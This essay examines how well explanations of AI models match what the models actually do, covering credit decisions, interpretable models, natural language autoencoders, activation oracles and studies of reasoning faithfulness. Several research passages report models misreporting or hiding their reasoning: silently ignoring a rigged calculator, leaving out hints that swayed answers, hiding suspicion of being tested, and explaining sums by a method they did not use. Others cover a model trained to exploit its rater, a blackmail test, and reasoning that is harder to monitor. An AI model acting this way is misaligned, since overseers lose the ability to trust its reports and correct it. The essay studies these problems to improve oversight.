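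A single refusal letter reveals very little, so neither danger justifies withholding the reasons from an applicant. The risk comes from giving many detailed explanations to anyone who asks. A bank can reduce it by limiting queries or giving less precise figures, but then outside researchers also learn less. AI companies have made a similar choice about their models' written reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries instead of the original reasoning traces. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the originals when it introduced its o1 model in 2024.

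### Seeing, knowing and having someone to look

Ananny and Crawford argue that seeing inside a system isn't the same as knowing and governing it, even when the model is easy to read. People often learn how a complicated system behaves by using it and watching it change, and a snapshot of its insides may soon be out of date. Disclosure can also fail to shift power. An applicant who learns that the bank's model is wrong about people like her still needs someone who can make the bank change it. Ananny and Crawford therefore recommend looking across a system, at the people and institutions around the model, as well as inside it.

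The flat experiments support the first part of this criticism, since participants could see every weight but still missed what the weights implied. One reply is that disclosure can help people who don't read it themselves. Few people read a company's accounts, but investors benefit because analysts and auditors do. Researchers, journalists and regulators can do this work for AI systems. Rudin and colleagues found the apparent error in the published description of COMPAS, and a defendant's lawyer can use their work without repeating the analysis.

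This reply answers the complaint that ordinary people cannot understand what a company publishes well enough, but it is weaker as an answer to concerns about power, because a researcher who finds a fault in a bank's model cannot order the bank to fix it. Experts also make mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists trusted two interpretability tools too much and misused them. Experts must also choose to examine a model, and while many researchers want to study a popular language model, hardly anyone would examine a regional bank's credit network unprompted.

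### When the links hold

NIST's claim that the properties support each other can be true only on average or under certain conditions, and those conditions differ from case to case. If the bank published its network's weights, anyone with a laptop could run the network, but nobody would be interested in studying it unless, for example, a regulator paid an auditor to do so. By contrast, many people would like to study frontier models, but current methods can explain only fragments of what these models do.

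Whether disclosure helps the loan officer depends on the task, what she already knows and what the screen adds. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that different decisions may need different kinds of support. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two earlier experiments and offers a reason. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive text but did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations added almost nothing to what readers could see for themselves.

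Familiarity with a problem may also affect which explanations help. In the study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces and their summaries seemed most useful to people who knew something about the problem, while arguments for and against the answer worked better for people who did not. The groups were small, so this finding is tentative.

The experiments on apartment prices suggest some simple precautions. The officer could write down her own view of an application before seeing the score, and software could flag unusual applications. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, though they did not test this.

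Companies disclose what they understand about their models when they gain by it or when someone can compel them to. A law could require developers to publish whatever they have already learned about how their models work. This would require no new research, unlike a duty to understand the whole model. But companies might then investigate less, since they would have to publish any fault they found, so the law would probably need to require some investigation too.

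## Whether understanding a model yields better explanations

If the bank's engineers fully understood their model, they would have accurate material for the applicant's refusal letter, but someone would still have to turn it into reasons she could use. Conversely, a clear, sensible letter is no evidence that anyone at the bank knows how the model works, or that the reasons it gives affected her score.

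### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for linking the two properties in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She criticizes the common practice of training a second, simpler model to imitate a black box and presenting the imitation as the explanation. If a bank had a perfect imitation of its neural network, she points out, it could use the imitation to make decisions and discard the network. An imperfect imitation that agrees with the network on 90% of applications gives a false account of the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

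An imitation of a model can match its answers without showing how the model reaches them. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history, and do not use race directly. But race is correlated with both in the American data Rudin has studied, so an imitation could predict such a model's answers fairly well with a rule that people are likely to be arrested because they are black. That rule would be a false account of how the model calculates its answers. Rudin suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions".

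An interpretable model avoids these problems because the explanation comes from the model itself. If the bank's rule is to refuse anyone with more than three missed payments, "you missed four payments" gives the actual reason for the refusal. Rudin therefore considers a ban on black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies that sell a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

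Her statement that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong" is too broad. It holds for a simple model that stands in for the whole network, but an account of one decision can be incomplete and still true. A counterfactual, for example, is true if someone has submitted the altered application and seen it pass. Sokol and Vogt make a more useful distinction. They trust explanations that a program extracts directly from a transparent model, using the model's own inputs, even after the decision. They are more wary of those that rely on a substitute model or a different representation of the data.

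### Accuracy, and readers who cannot follow

At least for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of incomes and missed payments, Rudin rejects the usual objection to her argument, that readable models are less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, she found that different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, which a readable model makes easier.

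Readable models do take more work to find. One method searches for the set of rules that minimises

(share of past cases the model gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, each extra rule must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The number of possible rule sets is enormous, and a poorly designed search might return one with 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three-line rule for predicting arrests, found the best possible list for the Florida records in under a minute.

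Alcarva's lender appears to be a counterexample to Rudin's claim. Its data were structured, yet the neural network was more accurate than the readable model. Given 1,000 pairs, each with one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, the network would rank about 58 more pairs correctly. This does not refute Rudin, because a better readable model might exist. But a bank could not assume that switching to a readable model would preserve accuracy. Under Rudin's weaker proposal, it would at least have the figures it needs to decide.

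The reply is much stronger for language models, since OpenAI's sparse models lost capability. Rudin accepts that deep learning has also brought major gains in computer vision, but she thinks engineers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

Another objection is that a faithful account may mean nothing to a layperson. Sokol and Vogt note that explanations of a transparent model come straight from the model, which limits how far they can be adapted to the audience. Suppose the bank's rule is to refuse anyone with "revolving utilisation above 0.8 and fewer than two open tradelines". The rule is short and exact, but most applicants would not understand it. Someone has to translate it into "you are using more than 80% of your credit card limits, and you have only one open credit account".

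This objection is correct, but interpretability still has an important advantage. Although understanding the model does not produce the letter, anyone who has both the rule and the letter that translates it can compare them. If the bank used a network, there would be no rule to check the letter against.

### Turning a model's activity into text

Language models are too large to replace with short rules, so researchers have built tools that try to describe what happens inside them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic published one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, in May 2026. It takes a model's activations for one token and produces a few short passages of English.

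The tool consists of two altered copies of the model. The verbaliser receives the activations in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only that description and tries to produce the original activations. Training adjusts both copies to make the reconstruction error as small as possible, much as it does for a sparse autoencoder. The researchers then compare this error with the error of a system that always guesses the average activation:

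fraction of variance explained = 1 − (tool's error ÷ average-guess error)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and the average guess scores 0. The tools for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training objective doesn't require readable English. The verbaliser could produce gibberish as long as the reconstructor could decode it, and in some early runs the text did become garbled while the score rose. The researchers now start by training both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. They checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that the text's ordinary meaning carries most of the information.

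The best evidence for the tool comes from cases where the researchers confirmed its output in other ways. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The team therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

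In another case, the team gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its earlier result. An attribution graph supported this account.

The researchers can also test a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was partway through a couplet, the tool's description suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the references to rabbits in this description to references to mice, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly.

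### How reliable the descriptions are

The descriptions contain many false statements, and further training did not reduce the rate. For example, the tool described a passage about Korean historical records as citing a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about general themes were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as hypotheses and read them for themes. Researchers can check statements about the passage by reading it, but they cannot check statements about the model's computation this way.

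The tool also writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Researchers then have to sample tokens, which can miss things. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens revealed less suspicion of being tested than the model had openly written down.

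Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the training score measures whether a description identifies a state, which a description can do while being wrong about what the state does. In their example, a description says that a state is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to find the right activations. If so, the claim about softening bad news could be deleted without changing the score. Replacing it with a false claim, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new wording changed the reconstruction.

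Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is some evidence that truth affects the score. But the effect was noisy, and they tested only claims about the input text, so the objection remains.

Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, but their objection barely weakens the Russian and calculator cases, where other evidence confirmed what the descriptions suggested. It matters more for the tool's findings about whether a model suspects it is being tested. The tool detected such suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned it. Making the tests more realistic generally reduced the figure or left it unchanged. Something inside the model clearly responds to the difference between tests and real use. It might be a belief about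 being tested or only a response to prompts that look artificial. A monitor could use either to warn researchers about unrepresentative tests, but explaining why the model behaved well would require knowing which it was.

Another kind of tool answers questions about a model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how to insert the activations into a prompt for a second model and ask about them in plain English, for example which language the text is in. The question itself can suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, they found that simple rewording shifted scores by about 10% in either direction, and that the oracles sometimes confidently made up answers.

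*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answer also doesn't indicate how certain it is. One remedy is to sample several answers and keep only those that mostly agree, which removes random mistakes but not errors the oracle makes every time. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such a problem, where oracles develop blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to report deception is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

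Simpler tools leave less room for made-up explanations. The improved lens that Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe applies one fixed linear calculation at each layer and outputs a list of concepts. A list is less likely than a paragraph to contain a made-up explanation, but the reader has to work out an explanation from the concepts.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

An explanation can be convincing without showing how the model reached its answer, even for a simple sum. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One path estimates the answer roughly, as "92ish" according to the technology site TechSpot. The other calculates the last digit exactly, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

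When someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes the method schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written but had to develop its own way of doing it, so its explanation need not match the method it used.

The explanation is a valid proof that the answer is 95, and a child could learn from it. But it would mislead an engineer, because the two accounts lead to different predictions about what happens when part of the process fails. If the last-digit path failed, the rough estimate should still put the answer in the nineties. Under the school method, a failure in the units column could also lose the carried 1 and put the answer in the eighties. Only an experiment inside the model can show which prediction is right.

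Researchers could see this mismatch because they had traced the paths. For most outputs nobody has traced them, so researchers need a test that does not require looking inside the model.

### Whether models mention the hints they use

Chen and colleagues (2025) used such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked reasoning models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's supposed opinion or an answer hidden in metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint.

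In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test with 12 open-weight models. He asked each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers.

| Study | Model | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 39% |
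| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest of 12 | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest of 12 | 89.9% |

The table can't be read as steady progress, because the studies used different models and different ways of judging an acknowledgement. Young reports that three judging methods, applied to the same 10,276 answers, produced overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. But the rates of the models he tested vary too widely for the judging method to explain. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

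Models least often acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and to someone else's opinion (53.9%), although Young had expected them to be least open about hints in metadata and hints that exploit the grading system. Ordinary users are most likely to introduce consistency and opinion hints by accident, for instance by mentioning what they think the answer is.

Young found hint-related keywords in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it, but the final answers may omit the hint simply because they are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

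The test is better at exposing bad explanations than at confirming good ones. A model's reasoning has left out a cause if it omits a hint that changed the answer, but even when it mentions the hint, the rest may still be invented. The result also depends on which influence the tester planted, and real influences are harder to identify.

Incomplete reasoning can still help catch misbehaviour, as Young acknowledges in discussing work by Baker and colleagues. If a model writes down a plan to cheat, the plan is revealing even if the model leaves out other parts of its reasoning. But this protection may be weakening. According to Lindsey, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

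### What attributions can miss

Feature attributions raise the same question, because a plausible set of highlighted words or pixels may have little to do with what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network. They replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output end. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which left no real connection between image and label to learn. If a map reflected what the original network had learned, it should have changed in both cases.

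Some methods passed, including plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps looked much the same after the researchers randomised the network's upper layers. These maps seemed reasonable because they traced the outlines of objects, but a simple edge detector produces similar pictures without using a trained network.

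Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the model's parameters. In an example from Rudin, the parts of a dog photograph highlighted as evidence for "Siberian husky" looked essentially the same as those highlighted for "transverse flute". The maps showed which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). The result rests on these assumptions:

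- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline.
- The method is linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of models are the sums of their attributions.
- The models under study are flexible enough to behave one way near a particular case and differently elsewhere, as neural networks can.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, two popular attribution methods, are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that someone who sees only the attributions from such a method may do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small increase in an input would raise the output.

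Two models with income as their only input show why. Suppose the baseline income is £20,000 and the applicant earns £40,000. Under model A, the score rises steadily from 500 to 550 between those incomes and continues to rise. Under model B, it climbs from 500 to 580 at £35,000, falls back to 550 at £40,000 and keeps falling. A complete method must give income an attribution of 50 in both cases, because the applicant's score is 50 points above the baseline score. Yet a pay rise would raise her score under A and lower it under B. The two credit models with identical Shapley values had a similar problem, but it came from an interaction between inputs, whereas this one arises with a single input.

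The theorem rules out a general guarantee that attributions alone will answer this kind of question, but they can still be informative for some models. If the bank knew that its model was linear, for example, an attribution would reveal whether more income helps. The bank could also test this directly by resubmitting the application with an income of £41,000 and comparing the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a similar approach: decide exactly what one wants to know, then query the model repeatedly.

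### Explanations as hypotheses

Imperfect explanations can still be useful because they can suggest hypotheses to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) studied an image classifier that was very good at recognising horses. Attribution maps highlighted a corner of the pictures where many of the horse photographs had a copyright tag, which suggested that the classifier was relying on the tag. The researchers confirmed this by adding the tag to a picture of a car, which the classifier then labelled a horse.

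Even Rudin describes a case where an explanation would have helped. A network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which appears on images from mobile machines. She concedes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this.

Šekrst and Geld accept that descriptions from autoencoders can serve as hypotheses, but they think treating them this way helps least where people need it most. Researchers can check an account of a rhyme by changing the rhyme. But if a description suggests that a production model has a hidden goal, nobody has a record of the model's true goals to compare it with. In experiments, researchers can plant a goal and see whether the tool finds it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a version of Claude trained to exploit flaws in the system that rated its answers. AI agents using the autoencoder could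 discover this goal without seeing the training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools.

That is encouraging, but the result depended on which layer the tool was trained on. The description from an autoencoder trained on a later layer included the model's particular biases but not the underlying motive. An auditor of an ordinary model would not know in advance which layer to choose. She could still test what the description predicts, for example by checking whether the model behaves differently when an answer would please the rating system but not the user. She would have reason to drop the hypothesis if the prediction failed, but other explanations might remain even if it succeeded.

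### Who can check an explanation

Understanding a model leads to a better explanation only if the explanation reflects that understanding, and an explanation helps people understand the model only if it matches the model's mechanism. Both therefore depend on checking whether the explanation is faithful, and the available checks differ in what they require.

| Check | What the tester needs | What a pass shows |
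|---|---|---|
| Undo the stated reason and resubmit the case | Permission to query the system | The stated reason affects the output |
| Plant a hint and look for it in the reasoning | Permission to query the system and read its reasoning | The reasoning includes that influence |
| Randomise the parameters | The model's weights | The explanation depends on what the model learned |
| Rebuild the activations from a description | The weights and a trained autoencoder | The description identifies the internal state |
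| Change an internal state and watch the output | The weights, suitable tools and expertise | The state has the predicted effect in the cases tested |

An applicant can do none of this alone, although if the bank used a short, published rule, she or an adviser could compare it with her letter. Outside researchers can run every check in the table on an open-weight model if they have the money and the tools. Only the developer and people it gives access to can examine the internals of a closed model, so the company that gains most from a plausible explanation may be the only one able to find out whether it is true.

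A bank supervisor is better placed than the applicant to check the reasons given for a refusal, and could start without understanding the network. American credit rules already require those reasons to be accurate. She could choose 100 refusal letters, reverse the fact cited as the main reason in each application, and have the bank score the applications again. If a letter gives missed payments as the main reason and removing them barely changes the score, she has grounds to challenge the letter. She should also change facts that the letters do not mention, such as the applicant's postcode, because a letter can give an accurate reason but omit a more important one.
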